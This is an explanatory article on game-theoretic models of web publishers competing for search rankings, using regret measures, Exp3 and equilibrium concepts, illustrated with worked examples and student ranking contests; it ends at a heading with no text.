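# Web publishers as online learners: regret, stability and welfare in the competition for rankings

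## How competition for rankings becomes a game

Competitive search is the study of search engines and recommender systems whose content comes from people who react to the ranking. A shop or a news site sees where its page ranked and edits the page to try to improve its position. This changes the competition its rivals face, so they edit their pages too. Researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science behind search engines, use game theory to work out where this process leads and who benefits. In some of this work, they model publishers as online learners, who repeatedly choose what to publish, and measure those choices by regret, which is the gap between what a publisher earned and what the best single fixed document would have earned in hindsight.

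*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest in which 52 students competed for rankings on 31 queries, such as "used car parts". Each student wrote for three queries, nearly always against four rivals, in plain text of at most 150 words. The organisers gave everyone the same relevant passage as an example. In each of eight rounds, they ranked the submissions, showed the students the result and let them revise. High places earned exam credit, but nobody told the students how the ranking worked.

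Most of them held first place for no more than three rounds, and students who were losing gradually made their texts more like the ones that had been winning. Meanwhile, the share of texts that annotators judged relevant fell. Raifer and colleagues take this as a sign that such edits do harm. But from the second round on, their ranking rule also rewarded moving away from the example passage, which may have caused some of the decline.

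Pages on the open web seem to change in similar ways. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) traced past versions of pages from ClueWeb09, a large research crawl of the web, and found changes that matched the students' edits. It had no direct evidence, however, that the pages' authors cared about the queries.

The industry term for such edits is search engine optimisation (SEO). In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024) use the term for changes that publishers make in response to rankings to rank better next time. Publishers want to rank highly because the top results attract most of the clicks. Some SEO is spam. In *Search results diversification in competitive search*, Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) distinguish such "black hat" tactics from "white hat" edits, which leave a document's quality intact. The game-theoretic work mostly studies white-hat edits.

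Recommender systems, such as those of YouTube and Spotify, create much the same incentive. They pick items for users who may not have typed anything, but suppliers still gain when the system picks their content. "Publisher" here means anyone who supplies content and can change it to gain exposure, on either kind of platform. Contributors whom a recommender platform also pays or rewards are usually called "creators".

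### Texts as points

Describing this competition mathematically requires a measure of how far a page is from what a user wants. Modern search provides one through embedding models, which are neural networks that turn a text into a list of numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and texts with similar meanings have points close together. The same model turns a query into a point in the same space.

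Mordo, Reinman and colleagues ran their own student competition on this basis. Forty students competed for seven rounds over 15 commercial queries, with four students per query, all starting from the same document. In the version that ranked by relevance alone, a document's score was the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the query's. The leading document stayed first in the next round 68% of the time and fell to second 26% of the time.

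The theory represents a document as a point in [0,1]^k, a list of k numbers between 0 and 1, and leaves out the text itself. Editing a page means moving its point. The user's information need, meaning what they are looking for, is another point in the same space. Publishers may choose any point, which assumes that somebody could write a text for every point.

### The publishers' game

The model that most of the regret results rest on comes from a group at the Technion in Haifa. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, set it out for a single information need, and Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, extended it to many. Its ingredients are these:

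- There are n publishers. Publisher i chooses one document x_i in [0,1]^k, and x without a subscript stands for everybody's documents together.
- Each publisher has an initial document x_i^0, the thing she would publish if rankings did not matter.
- Users have information needs. A single need is a point x*, and a demand distribution P* gives the share of users who have each need.
- A distance d measures how far apart two points are, on a scale from 0 to 1.
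- A ranking function r takes all the documents and one need, and returns each publisher's share of exposure, r_i(x; x*). The shares add up to 1.

The publisher's payoff is her expected exposure minus a charge for straying from her initial document:

u_i(x) = E[r_i(x; x*)] − λ_i · d(x_i, x_i^0)

The E stands for the average over needs drawn from P*. Suppose three quarters of the people who type "used car parts" want prices and the rest want a nearby scrapyard. A page that gets all the exposure for the first need and none for the second has an expected exposure of 0.75.

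λ_i, which is always positive, measures how much a publisher values staying close to her initial document relative to gaining exposure. At λ_i = 0.5, publishing something as different as possible from her initial document lowers her payoff by as much as reaching half the audience raises it. λ_i is close to zero for a content farm that will publish anything, and high for a manufacturer whose page has to describe one particular product.

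In their earlier model, Raifer and colleagues meant the cost to cover both the labour of rewriting and the penalty for drifting away from what the publisher meant to say. It depended on the change since the previous round, so a publisher incurred it once for an edit and could then leave the page alone at no further cost. In the publishers' game, the cost depends on the distance from the initial document, and in repeated play it recurs every round. This suits the penalty for drifting much better than the labour of rewriting. The work of a rewrite ends when the edit is done, whereas a shop that leads with products it would rather not sell bears the cost for as long as the page is up.

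The platform has only one lever in this model, the ranking function. It cannot pay anybody. The simplest choice is winner-takes-all ranking, which gives all the exposure for a need to the document closest to it and splits the exposure equally in a tie:

r_i(x; x*) = 1/m if x_i is one of the m documents closest to x*, and 0 otherwise

The probability ranking principle says that a search engine should order documents by how likely they are to be relevant. It is the theoretical foundation of most retrieval methods. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) pointed out that the principle does not account for authors changing their documents after they see the ranking.

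### Equilibrium and welfare

A set of documents is a Nash equilibrium if no publisher can raise her payoff by changing her own document while the others leave theirs as they are. In symbols, for every publisher i and every alternative document y,

u_i(y, x_−i) ≤ u_i(x)

where x_−i means everybody's documents except hers. This is what the theory means by a settled state: nobody has a reason to edit. Exact equilibrium is a lot to ask of a simulation, or of people, so the literature also uses a looser version. In an ε-equilibrium nobody can gain more than ε by changing her document alone.

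Both definitions require each publisher to settle on one definite document. Game theorists often allow players to randomise, and an equilibrium in lotteries over documents can exist where no ordinary one does. In their 2023 paper Madmon and colleagues decline that way out. A lottery leaves the platform unable to predict what content will be available, and it obliges publishers to keep generating new versions, which costs money if a language model writes them. A user who needs a fact also wants the most informative page every time, and variety for its own sake does nothing for her. (They concede that entertainment may be different.)

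Whether a settled state is a good one is another matter, and the model has separate measures for the two sides. Publishers' welfare is the sum of the payoffs. Exposure always adds up to 1, so when λ is common to all publishers the sum reduces to

publishers' welfare = 1 − λ · Σ d(x_i, x_i^0)

The ranking function no longer appears in the formula. It affects the total only through the documents it induces publishers to write. For a given set of documents, it just determines how exposure is divided among them. Publishers as a group therefore lose from every move away from their initial documents, because any exposure one publisher gains is lost by others and the edit itself has a cost.

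Users' welfare is the expected relevance of the document a user sees first, where the relevance of a document to a need is 1 minus the distance between them:

users' welfare = E[Σ r_i(x; x*) · (1 − d(x_i, x*))]

If documents never changed, winner-takes-all ranking would be the best rule by this measure, because it always shows the most relevant document. Any argument for another rule therefore depends on how publishers change their documents in response to the ranking.

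### Two publishers on a line

In a small example, two publishers compete and documents have one dimension, so each document is a number between 0 and 1. Every user has the same information need, at 1, and both initial documents are at 0, as far from the need as possible. Distance is the squared difference, d(a, b) = (a − b)². Both publishers have λ = 1, so moving a document all the way to the need lowers a publisher's utility by exactly as much as winning the whole audience raises it. The ranking is winner-takes-all.

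If neither publisher edits, they tie, and each gets half the exposure at no cost. Each publisher's payoff is 0.5, so publishers' welfare is 1. Users' welfare is 0 because the document they see is at distance 1 from what they want.

If publisher 1 now moves to 0.5 while publisher 2 stays put, publisher 1 is closer to the need and takes all the exposure. The move has a cost of 0.5² = 0.25, so her payoff rises to 0.75, while publisher 2 gets nothing. Publishers' welfare falls to 0.75, and users' welfare rises from 0 to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

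If both go all the way to 1, they tie again, and each has half the exposure minus a cost of 1.

| Documents (x_1, x_2) | Payoff of publisher 1 | Payoff of publisher 2 | Publishers' welfare | Users' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The pair (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium, since publisher 1 gained 0.25 by leaving it. She could have gained more with a smaller edit, since moving to 0.1 wins the same exposure at a cost of only 0.01. As her edit shrinks toward 0, her gain approaches but never reaches 0.5, so 0.5 is the smallest ε for which (0, 0) is an ε-equilibrium. The pair (1, 1) is not an equilibrium either, because either publisher would do better by returning to 0 for a payoff of 0. This game has no Nash equilibrium under winner-takes-all ranking, a result Madmon and colleagues proved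 in 2023 for every λ above 1/2.

The one-dimensional case is also useful for understanding higher dimensions. Suppose there is a single need, d is ordinary straight-line distance or its square, and moving closer to the need never reduces a publisher's exposure. For any document off the line segment from her initial document to the need, the nearest point on the segment is closer to both. Moving there reduces her penalty for departing from her initial document without reducing her exposure, whatever her rivals do. In a space of any dimension, a sensible publisher therefore only has to choose how far to move along her own segment.

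### What the model simplifies

Only first place counts in the game. Madmon and colleagues defend this assumption by citing studies in which users tended to rephrase a query rather than read past the first result. The student competitions are weak evidence against it. Raifer and colleagues at first gave the winner two thirds of a point and everyone else a third, and many students who were not winning stopped revising. From the fifth round they gave a full point for first place, two thirds for second, a third for third and nothing below that. The new scheme also changed the size of the top prize and the penalty for coming last, so it cannot show that students wanted second place. The experimenters did, however, think that lower places should be worth something.

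Each publisher in the game has a single document that must serve every need, whereas a real site can aim different pages at different needs. This restriction can matter a good deal for stability. Nachimovsky and Raiber studied a related game, without a penalty for editing, in which a publisher divides one document's emphasis among several queries and tries to win as many of them as possible. With one query, an equilibrium always exists. With two publishers and four queries, an equilibrium exists only if the emphasis that scores highest for a query is at most a third of the document.

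The model uses the same distance d to measure both how relevant a document is and how much the publisher gives up by writing it, which is probably its most serious simplification. With squared distance, a publisher in the example who goes halfway to the need makes a quarter of the full sacrifice and achieves three quarters of the full relevance. With the plain difference |a − b|, both figures are half. In real publishing, the two curves need not have the same shape, and two texts that an embedding model places close together need not be easy to turn into one another. Any welfare figure from the model depends on this choice of distance.

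In the game, publishers also know what users want and how the ranking works. The 2023 paper defends this assumption for niche domains, where a few specialists know their readers and the platform well. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) makes the same assumption about the ranking function and treats games in which publishers have only probabilistic beliefs about it as out of scope. The students writing about used car parts lacked this knowledge and worked from the previous rankings and each other's texts.

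## What regret measures and why publishers might minimise it

The students writing about used car parts could not have computed a Nash equilibrium, because they did not know how the ranking worked. But they could look back over the rounds they had played and ask whether some other text would have done better. External regret puts a number on that question. For publisher i after T rounds it is

Reg_i(T) = max_y Σ_t u_i(y, x_−i(t)) − Σ_t u_i(x(t))

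Here x(t) stands for everybody's documents in round t, and both sums run from round 1 to round T. The second sum is what the publisher actually earned. The first sum takes a single document y, puts it in place of hers in every round, leaves the rivals' documents exactly as they were, and adds up what she would have earned. The "max" picks the y that makes this total largest, a document she could have identified only with hindsight. (Minmax regret, despite the name, is a criterion for choosing a document without knowing the ranking function, and it needs no record of past rounds.)

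The benchmark is modest because it uses the same document throughout. A publisher who adapts well can do better than every fixed document, in which case her regret is negative.

### Three rounds on a line

The two-publisher game on a line works as an example if a gentler ranking replaces winner-takes-all. A proportional ranking function gives each publisher exposure in proportion to a score:

r_i(x; x*) = g(d(x_i, x*)) / Σ_j g(d(x_j, x*))

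The activation function g converts a document's distance from the information need into a score, which falls as the distance grows. Here g(t) = 2 − t, so a document that matches the need exactly scores 2 and a document at distance 1 scores 1. As before, the need is at 1, both initial documents are at 0, and distance is the squared difference. λ is now 0.5, and each publisher chooses among the documents 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

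Suppose the rival publishes 0, 0.5 and 0.5 over three rounds, while the publisher publishes 0, 0 and 0.5. In round 2 she scores 1 against the rival's 1.75, so she gets 1/2.75 = 0.364 of the exposure and incurs no penalty. In round 3 both score 1.75, so she gets half the exposure and incurs a penalty of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for leaving her initial document.

| Document | Round 1 (rival at 0) | Round 2 (rival at 0.5) | Round 3 (rival at 0.5) | Total |
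|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.500 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 1.227 |
| Always 0.25 | 0.558 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 1.398 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.261 |
| Always 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.233 |
| Her actual choices (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.364 | 0.375 | 1.239 |

Her regret is 1.398 − 1.239 = 0.159, or about 0.053 per round. Allowing every document between 0 and 1 would barely change her regret, since the best one is close to 0.254. The game is easy because 0.25 earns more than the other three documents whatever the rival does.

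A publisher is a no-regret learner if her average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Her total regret may keep growing, provided it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if her total regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so her average regret falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

### What a publisher finds out after each round

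Madmon and colleagues assume gradient feedback. After each round, every publisher learns the slope of her payoff at the document she published, which is how much a small move in any direction would have raised or lowered that payoff. In the example, the three slopes are +0.50, +0.46 and −0.36. From these she learns that 0 was too far from the need and that 0.5 was too close to it to be worth the cost. After three rounds she knows to look between those two points, although she has never published anything there.

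With bandit feedback, the publisher has much less information, because she sees only what her own document earned. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, make this assumption about creators on recommendation platforms, who in their view can only learn by trial and error. In the example, the publisher would know that 0 earned 0.500 and later 0.364, and that 0.5 earned 0.375. She could not compute her regret, because she would not see the table's row for 0.25.

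Learning is still possible. A standard method is Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) sets out for a learner with a finite list of K options. For a publisher it works like this:

1. Draw a document at random from the current probabilities, which start out equal.
2. Publish it, and convert the payoff into a loss between 0 and 1. Payoffs in the example lie between −0.5 and 1, so the loss is (1 − payoff)/1.5.
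3. Divide the loss by the probability of having drawn that document. Add the result to the document's running total, and leave the other totals alone.
4. Give every document the weight exp(−η × running total), and divide the weights by their sum to get the next round's probabilities. The learning rate η controls how strongly she reacts to one result.

The division in step 3 corrects for the losses she does not see. If she draws a document one time in ten, she sees its loss one time in ten, so counting that loss tenfold gives the right figure on average. The random draw in step 1 makes her next document harder for rivals to predict. If they could predict it, they might make it do badly every time, and against the worst such opponent any predictable method has a regret of at least half a point of loss per round.

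If she plans for 100 rounds, the recommended η is √(2 ln K / (100K)), or about 0.083 for four documents. Suppose her draws are 0, 0 and 0.5, as before. Her loss in round 1 is 0.333. She divides it by 0.25, the probability of drawing document 0, to get 1.333, and that probability falls from 25% to 23.0%. After round 3, the probabilities are 21.1% for 0, 27.4% for 0.25, 24.1% for 0.5 and 27.4% for 1. Document 1 is by far the worst of the four, but it is tied for the highest probability because she has never tried it. Each trial lowers the probability of the document tried, and good documents end up with higher probabilities only because their trials lower them less.

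This is slow. Exp3 keeps expected regret after n rounds below √(2nK ln K), measured in losses, whatever the rivals do. With four documents and 100 rounds, that bound is 33 points of loss, or 50 points of payoff. This averages half a point of payoff per round, which is more than the gap between the best and worst documents in the example, so the guarantee rules nothing out at that stage. Bringing the guaranteed average down to 0.05 takes about 10,000 rounds, or 27 years at one edit a day. No other method can do much better in the worst case. The bound is also an average over her random draws, so a single unlucky run can be far worse.

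Publishers learn faster when they have better information or less hostile rivals. If a publisher can see the payoffs of all K documents, the regret bound loses its factor of √K. *Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) gives a family of algorithms that use this information. Their regret grows only logarithmically in T when every player uses one of them, and as √T against arbitrary opponents.

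### Would real publishers minimise regret?

Madmon and colleagues base their case for regret minimisation on how businesses buy search engine optimisation (SEO). Many publishers hire SEO experts and judge them in hindsight by how much better the results would have been if the experts had foreseen what competitors would publish. This shortfall is the regret, and on this view the experts are paid to keep it low. The argument holds only if experts choose documents repeatedly, see the results, and have a workable method.

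Publishers do revise their pages repeatedly, but somebody has to write each new version, and Exp3 changes the page in about three rounds out of four while the four probabilities are nearly equal. The publishers' game does not count this work. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) report in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that when every switch carries a penalty, a learner with bandit feedback cannot in general keep regret below the order of T^(2/3). After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is 464, compared with 100 for the square root of T. Average regret per round still goes to zero, so the penalty slows learning but does not prevent it. Late results are a milder problem, and *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) adapts Exp3 to them by updating the probabilities only after a batch of rounds.

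The objection about cost may be weaker when language models write the documents, because they can generate text at low cost. *RLRF* (2025) trains language models to act as publishers, using their documents' rankings as the training signal. Such a publisher can produce a new version whenever the method requires one.

Publishers see the positions and visitor numbers of the pages they publish, but not how other pages would have ranked. Exp3 can work with this limited feedback, but it is a problem for the argument about hindsight, because the client cannot see how the unpublished pages would have ranked either. He can see that traffic fell last month or that a competitor now ranks above him, but neither of those is regret. Also, an expert who knew the competitors' strategies in advance could publish a different page each round, whereas external regret uses a single page that stays up throughout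 as its benchmark. The practice Madmon and colleagues describe is evidence that people in this business look back and compare, but weaker evidence that they compare with the benchmark in the formula.

Exp3 needs a finite list of documents, which can be long. Four possible values on each of three coordinates make 64 documents, which raises the number of rounds from the 10,000 above to about 480,000. Gradient-based methods don't need a list, but they do need well-behaved payoffs. Madmon and colleagues know of no algorithm that guarantees low regret in their continuous setting when a publisher's payoff is not concave in her own document, meaning that the payoff curve does not always bend downwards.

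On real platforms, the ranking function keeps changing. *RLRF* describes search algorithms and publishers' edits as evolving together. Exp3's bound still holds in this setting because it applies to any sequence of payoffs, including those from a ranking function rewritten every night. But the benchmark becomes easier to meet. Suppose page A gets all the exposure for 50 rounds and none for the next 50, while page B does the reverse. Either page, left up throughout, earns 50. A publisher who also earns 50 has no regret, even though switching pages on the day of the update would have earned her 100. Changes to the ranking function weaken results about equilibrium more, because the rounds before and after an update belong to different games.

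The best argument for assuming that publishers minimise regret is that the assumption is weak. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, point out that players have no regret at a Nash equilibrium but can also have none outside it. In their auction experiment, some people came close to having no regret and others stayed far from it. A publisher can minimise regret without knowing her rivals' payoffs, or even that she has rivals. It is therefore much easier to believe that publishers roughly minimise regret than that they compute an equilibrium, although the worst-case figures for bandit feedback suggest that their regret could take a long time to become small.

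### Rivals who would have reacted

The formula calculates what y would have earned against the documents the publisher's rivals actually published, but if she had published y, they might have published something else. The benchmark comes from problems where this does not arise, such as weather forecasting, where the forecast does not affect the weather. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, sets up the basic problem with a table of losses that is complete before the first round. Competitive search, however, is premised on publishers responding to each other.

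Policy regret repairs the comparison. It measures the publisher against the best fixed document too, but lets the rivals react as they would have done had she published it all along:

P(T) = max_y Σ_t u_t(y, …, y) − Σ_t u_t(x_1, …, x_t)

where u_t is her payoff in round t as a function of everything she has published up to then, rivals' reactions included.

The difference shows up in the example if the rival starts at 0 and then copies what the publisher did in the previous round. If she always publishes 0, so does the rival, and each earns 0.5 a round. If she always publishes 0.25, she has an advantage in round 1, but the rival matches her from round 2 onwards and each then earns 0.469 a round.

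| Her document against the copycat | Payoff over 100 rounds | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 50.0 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Always 0.25 | 47.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

External regret ranks the two choices in the wrong order. It counts a missed gain against the publisher at 0, but the publisher could have made that gain only if its rival had stayed put, which the rival would not have done.

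If publishers can choose only 0 or 0.25, this game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each publisher does better at 0.25 whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay at 0. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use the standard version of the dilemma to criticise external regret. With their payoffs, players who minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players who follow tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move, earn 0.6 each per round, but their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

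For publishers, though, "cooperation" means that both leave their irrelevant pages as they are. Users' welfare is 0 when both documents are at 0 and 0.4375 when both are at 0.25. A model built on external regret predicts more competition than a model of publishers who anticipate reactions, and in this example competition benefits users. Whether real publishers anticipate reactions therefore matters when using such a model to predict users' welfare.

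The two measures can conflict completely. Arora and colleagues construct an environment in which a player gets 1/2 for repeating the action she took in the previous two rounds, 1 for switching after such a run, and 0 whenever her previous two actions differed. Repeating one action forever is the best she can do. But external regret compares this with switching in every round as if that had no effect on later payoffs, so her external regret after T rounds is T/2. Any play that keeps external regret low in this environment earns almost nothing.

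That environment is contrived, and Arora and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears in two-player games if both players use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few rounds of the history would hardly change what it does next. In such games, low external regret implies low policy regret. Exp3 is stable, but a copycat is not, because its next move depends entirely on the last round. The students in the 2017 contest who gradually made their texts more like recent winners fall somewhere in between, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to people like them.

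A publisher can also keep policy regret low against rivals who remember only the last few rounds. It keeps each document up for a block of rounds longer than their memory and runs an ordinary no-regret algorithm that treats each block as one round. The guarantee still holds, though it is somewhat weaker. Slow edits, which are a problem for Exp3, help here because a page has to stay up for a while before its author can see how competitors respond. Liu and colleagues study a stronger form of regret, which compares the player with strategies that themselves react to history. They prove that no method can keep this regret low in general without limits on how much the players remember.

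### Where no-regret play leads

If every publisher has low regret, the distribution of their joint choices over time is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a document for each publisher from a known distribution, where the draws may depend on each other. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no publisher would gain on average by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and publish the same document every time. If a publisher could gain at most ε by doing this, the distribution is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium.

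The link to regret takes only a few lines. Take the record of T rounds, and let the mediator pick one of those rounds at random and hand out the documents from it. A publisher who insists on y instead gains, on average,

(1/T) · Σ_t [u_i(y, x_−i(t)) − u_i(x(t))]

which is at most Reg_i(T)/T, by the definition of regret. So if nobody's average regret exceeds ε, the record is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, as *The concentration game* (2026) also states. In the three-round example the rival's regret is 0.150 and the publisher's is 0.159, so the record is already such an equilibrium with ε = 0.159/3 = 0.053. In any finite game, as all regrets per round go to zero, the record approaches the set of exact coarse correlated equilibria. Nothing here depends on the ranking function.

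How much this says depends on how large the set is. In the four-document example it has one member, with both publishers always at 0.25, because committing to 0.25 beats any distribution that puts weight elsewhere. Now bring back winner-takes-all ranking, raise λ to 2.4 and leave the publishers three documents: 0, 0.25 and 0.5. No pair of documents is a Nash equilibrium. But suppose each publisher independently picks 0 with probability 0.1, 0.25 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.7. Against a rival who does this, every document earns 0.05:

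- 0 earns 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- 0.25 earns 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.05.
- 0.5 earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.05.

No publisher gains by committing to one document, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It contains no stable document. A publisher who redraws her document each round changes her page 46% of the time, and this can continue forever without anyone accumulating regret.

Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021) warn in *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* that convergence concerns how often each combination of choices occurs over the whole record, and that play can still cycle or become chaotic from one round to the next. They also warn that some coarse correlated equilibria consist entirely of strictly dominated choices, which are choices that are worse than some single alternative whatever the other players do. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in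 which players also have weaker versions of the usual moves.

A player can keep making obviously inferior choices and still have no external regret. Suppose demand rotates daily among three topics (prices, delivery and repairs), and only a page on the day's topic gets any exposure. A publisher always matches the topic but uploads a slow-loading version of the page, which loses 5% of that exposure. Over 30 days she earns 28.5. The best fixed page, a fast one on a single topic, earns 10. Her external regret is therefore −18.5, although a fast page on the same topic would have earned her more every day.

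Swap regret catches this. It compares what she earned with what she would have earned under the best rule of the form "whenever I published this, publish that instead":

Swap_i(T) = max_σ Σ_t u_i(σ(x_i(t)), x_−i(t)) − Σ_t u_i(x(t))

where σ assigns a replacement to each document. Replacing every slow page with its fast version would have earned 30, so her swap regret is 1.5. Since σ may send every document to the same y, swap regret is never smaller than external regret. There are known ways to convert an algorithm for external regret into one for swap regret, as *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games* (2025) notes.

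If all players have low swap regret, the record approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by departing from the mediator's instruction even after hearing it. Madmon and colleagues say in one footnote that they mean external regret, not swap regret, but in another that no-regret dynamics converge to a correlated equilibrium in general games. Low external regret guarantees convergence only to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Their broader point, that even a correlated equilibrium can leave publishers changing their pages indefinitely, still holds. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one, so the weaker guarantee allows the same behaviour.

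## Choosing documents without knowing the ranking function

External, swap and policy regret measure a publisher's performance over rounds she has already played. She can use minmax regret to choose her next document when she does not know which of several ranking functions the platform uses. For each document she could write, she finds her largest possible regret across those functions, then picks the document for which it is smallest.

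Suppose a shop can write a page that is mostly prices, mostly repair advice, or an equal mix of the two. It knows only that the ranking favours either prices or advice.

| Page | Exposure if the ranking favours prices | Exposure if the ranking favours advice | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Advice | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Half and half | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The half-and-half page is never the best choice, but it never falls more than 0.3 short of the best, so minmax regret selects it. The shop doesn't need to judge which ranking is more likely. The criterion comes from decision theory, and in 2004 Nathanael Hyafil and Craig Boutilier based an equilibrium concept for games on it. Their paper *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) calls it the most natural criterion for players who have no probabilities.

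In symbols, let R be the set of ranking functions that a publisher thinks possible, and write u_i(x; r) for her payoff when the ranking function is r. Her largest regret is

MR_i(x) = max_{r in R} [ max_y u_i(y, x_−i; r) − u_i(x; r) ]

A set of documents is a minmax regret equilibrium if each publisher's document minimizes her MR_i, given the documents the others publish.

A publisher can satisfy this criterion and still have high external regret. If the ranking favours prices for 100 rounds and the shop leaves its half-and-half page up, its external regret is 30 and still growing. To do better, the shop has to learn about the ranking function from the results.

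### Searching for the peak

Raifer and colleagues analyse a repeated game that adds this kind of learning. They represent each document as a number from 0 to 1, which might measure how heavily a page uses the words of the query. They assume that the ranking function is single-peaked, meaning that scores rise up to one best value and fall beyond it. For example, adding query words to a page raises its score until the page starts to look like spam.

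Each publisher has a finite list of documents she can write, and no document is on two lists. In each round, the publisher of the top-ranked document earns 1 and the others earn 0. A publisher who changes her document also loses c times its distance from her previous one, where c is small enough that this penalty is always less than 1.

Nobody knows where the peak is, but every ranking narrows the range where it could be. If a document at 0.43 beats one at 0.10, the peak must be to the right of 0.10, because scores only fall to the right of a peak. Likewise, if a document loses to one on its left, the peak must be to the left of the losing document.

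Raifer and colleagues prove that the game has a minmax regret equilibrium by constructing one. In round 1, everybody publishes her initial document. After that, each publisher looks at the documents on her list that could still be the peak and publishes the one closest to her last document. The proof works backwards from the final round:

1. A document that cannot be the peak cannot win against rivals who follow the rule, so paying to move to one is a waste.
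2. Any document that could still be the peak might win. Failing to publish one risks losing a whole win, which is worth more than any cost of moving.
3. Among those documents, the closest is the cheapest, so the publisher chooses it. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the start.

Losers therefore move towards the last winner. A loser to the left of the winner knows that the peak is to her right, and of the documents worth trying, the next one in that direction takes the least effort. The winner keeps her document because it could still be the peak and keeping it takes no effort.

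Suppose there are three publishers, A, B and C. A can write documents at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and so on up to 0.90, B at 0.03, 0.13, 0.23 and so on, and C at 0.06, 0.16, 0.26 and so on. The ranking function ranks documents higher the closer they are to 0.57, but none of the publishers knows that number.

| Round | A | B | C | Winner | The peak must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.86 | B | 0.10 and 0.86 |
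| 2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.76 | B | 0.20 and 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.66 | C | 0.43 and 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.66 | B | 0.50 and 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.56 | C | 0.53 and 0.60 |

After round 5, only C's document, at 0.56, could be the peak, so A and B have nothing left to try. In Mordo and colleagues' extension of the model, such publishers republish their previous documents, so the competition ends. The three documents started 0.76 apart and finish within 0.07 of each other.

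A's last move is an exception to the rule about losers. She moves from a document 0.03 away from the round 4 winner to one 0.07 away from it, because her list has no document between 0.50 and 0.53. The result about losers therefore requires lists without such gaps.

A more serious problem is that the proof doesn't compare moving with staying put. Suppose that round 4 is the last round, that c is 0.01, and that B and C publish what the table shows. If A moves to 0.50 and a page at 0.60 would have won, her regret is 0.999. If she stays at 0.30, she is certain to lose, but her regret is at most 0.998, because moving to any winning page would have reduced her payoff by at least 0.002. By the definition of minmax regret, she should stay. The difference is tiny, and with many rounds left she has a good reason to move, since a publisher who stays put may lose all of them. But when a publisher either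 wins or gets nothing, almost every choice has a maximum regret close to 1. Minmax regret contributes little to the movement towards the winner, which comes mainly from the single peak and the preference for small steps.

### What the students did

In the 2017 contest, texts were ranked by LambdaMART, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. It used 25 features of each text, such as the share of the query's words that appeared in it, and the students knew none of them. Raifer and colleagues looked at texts that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. For each feature, they separated the texts that started below the winners' value from those that started above it. Both groups' values moved towards those of the winners, whose average values stayed fairly steady. Students who had won tended not to change their texts.

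Some of this convergence comes from how the researchers chose the texts. The text in the final round of each series is itself the winner, so it is bound to resemble one, and the comparison omits students who kept losing. The gradual approach from both sides in the earlier rounds is better evidence of convergence.

The researchers also tried to predict which loser would win next, using only rounds in which the winner changed. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 15 measures of how a text had changed and how close it was to the last winner. The classifier had no information about how the ranker worked. Its accuracy was 0.878, compared with 0.753 for predicting that every text will lose. That baseline is high because only one of about four candidates per query wins.

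The other measure they report, F1, combines the share of predicted winners that were real with the share of real winners that the method found. It is easier to interpret than accuracy here because the forest named exactly one winner per query, so its F1 of 0.752 means it named the right student about three times in four. Random picks were right about one time in four, and picking the student with the most past wins was right 36% of the time.

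Texts closer to the last winner did better, as the theory suggests. But adding words from the query also helped, whether or not the winner had used them. A forest given only these query-word changes still reached an accuracy of 0.821. The predictions show which edits worked with this ranker, but they cannot show that students were minimising their largest regret.

### Simpler reasons to copy

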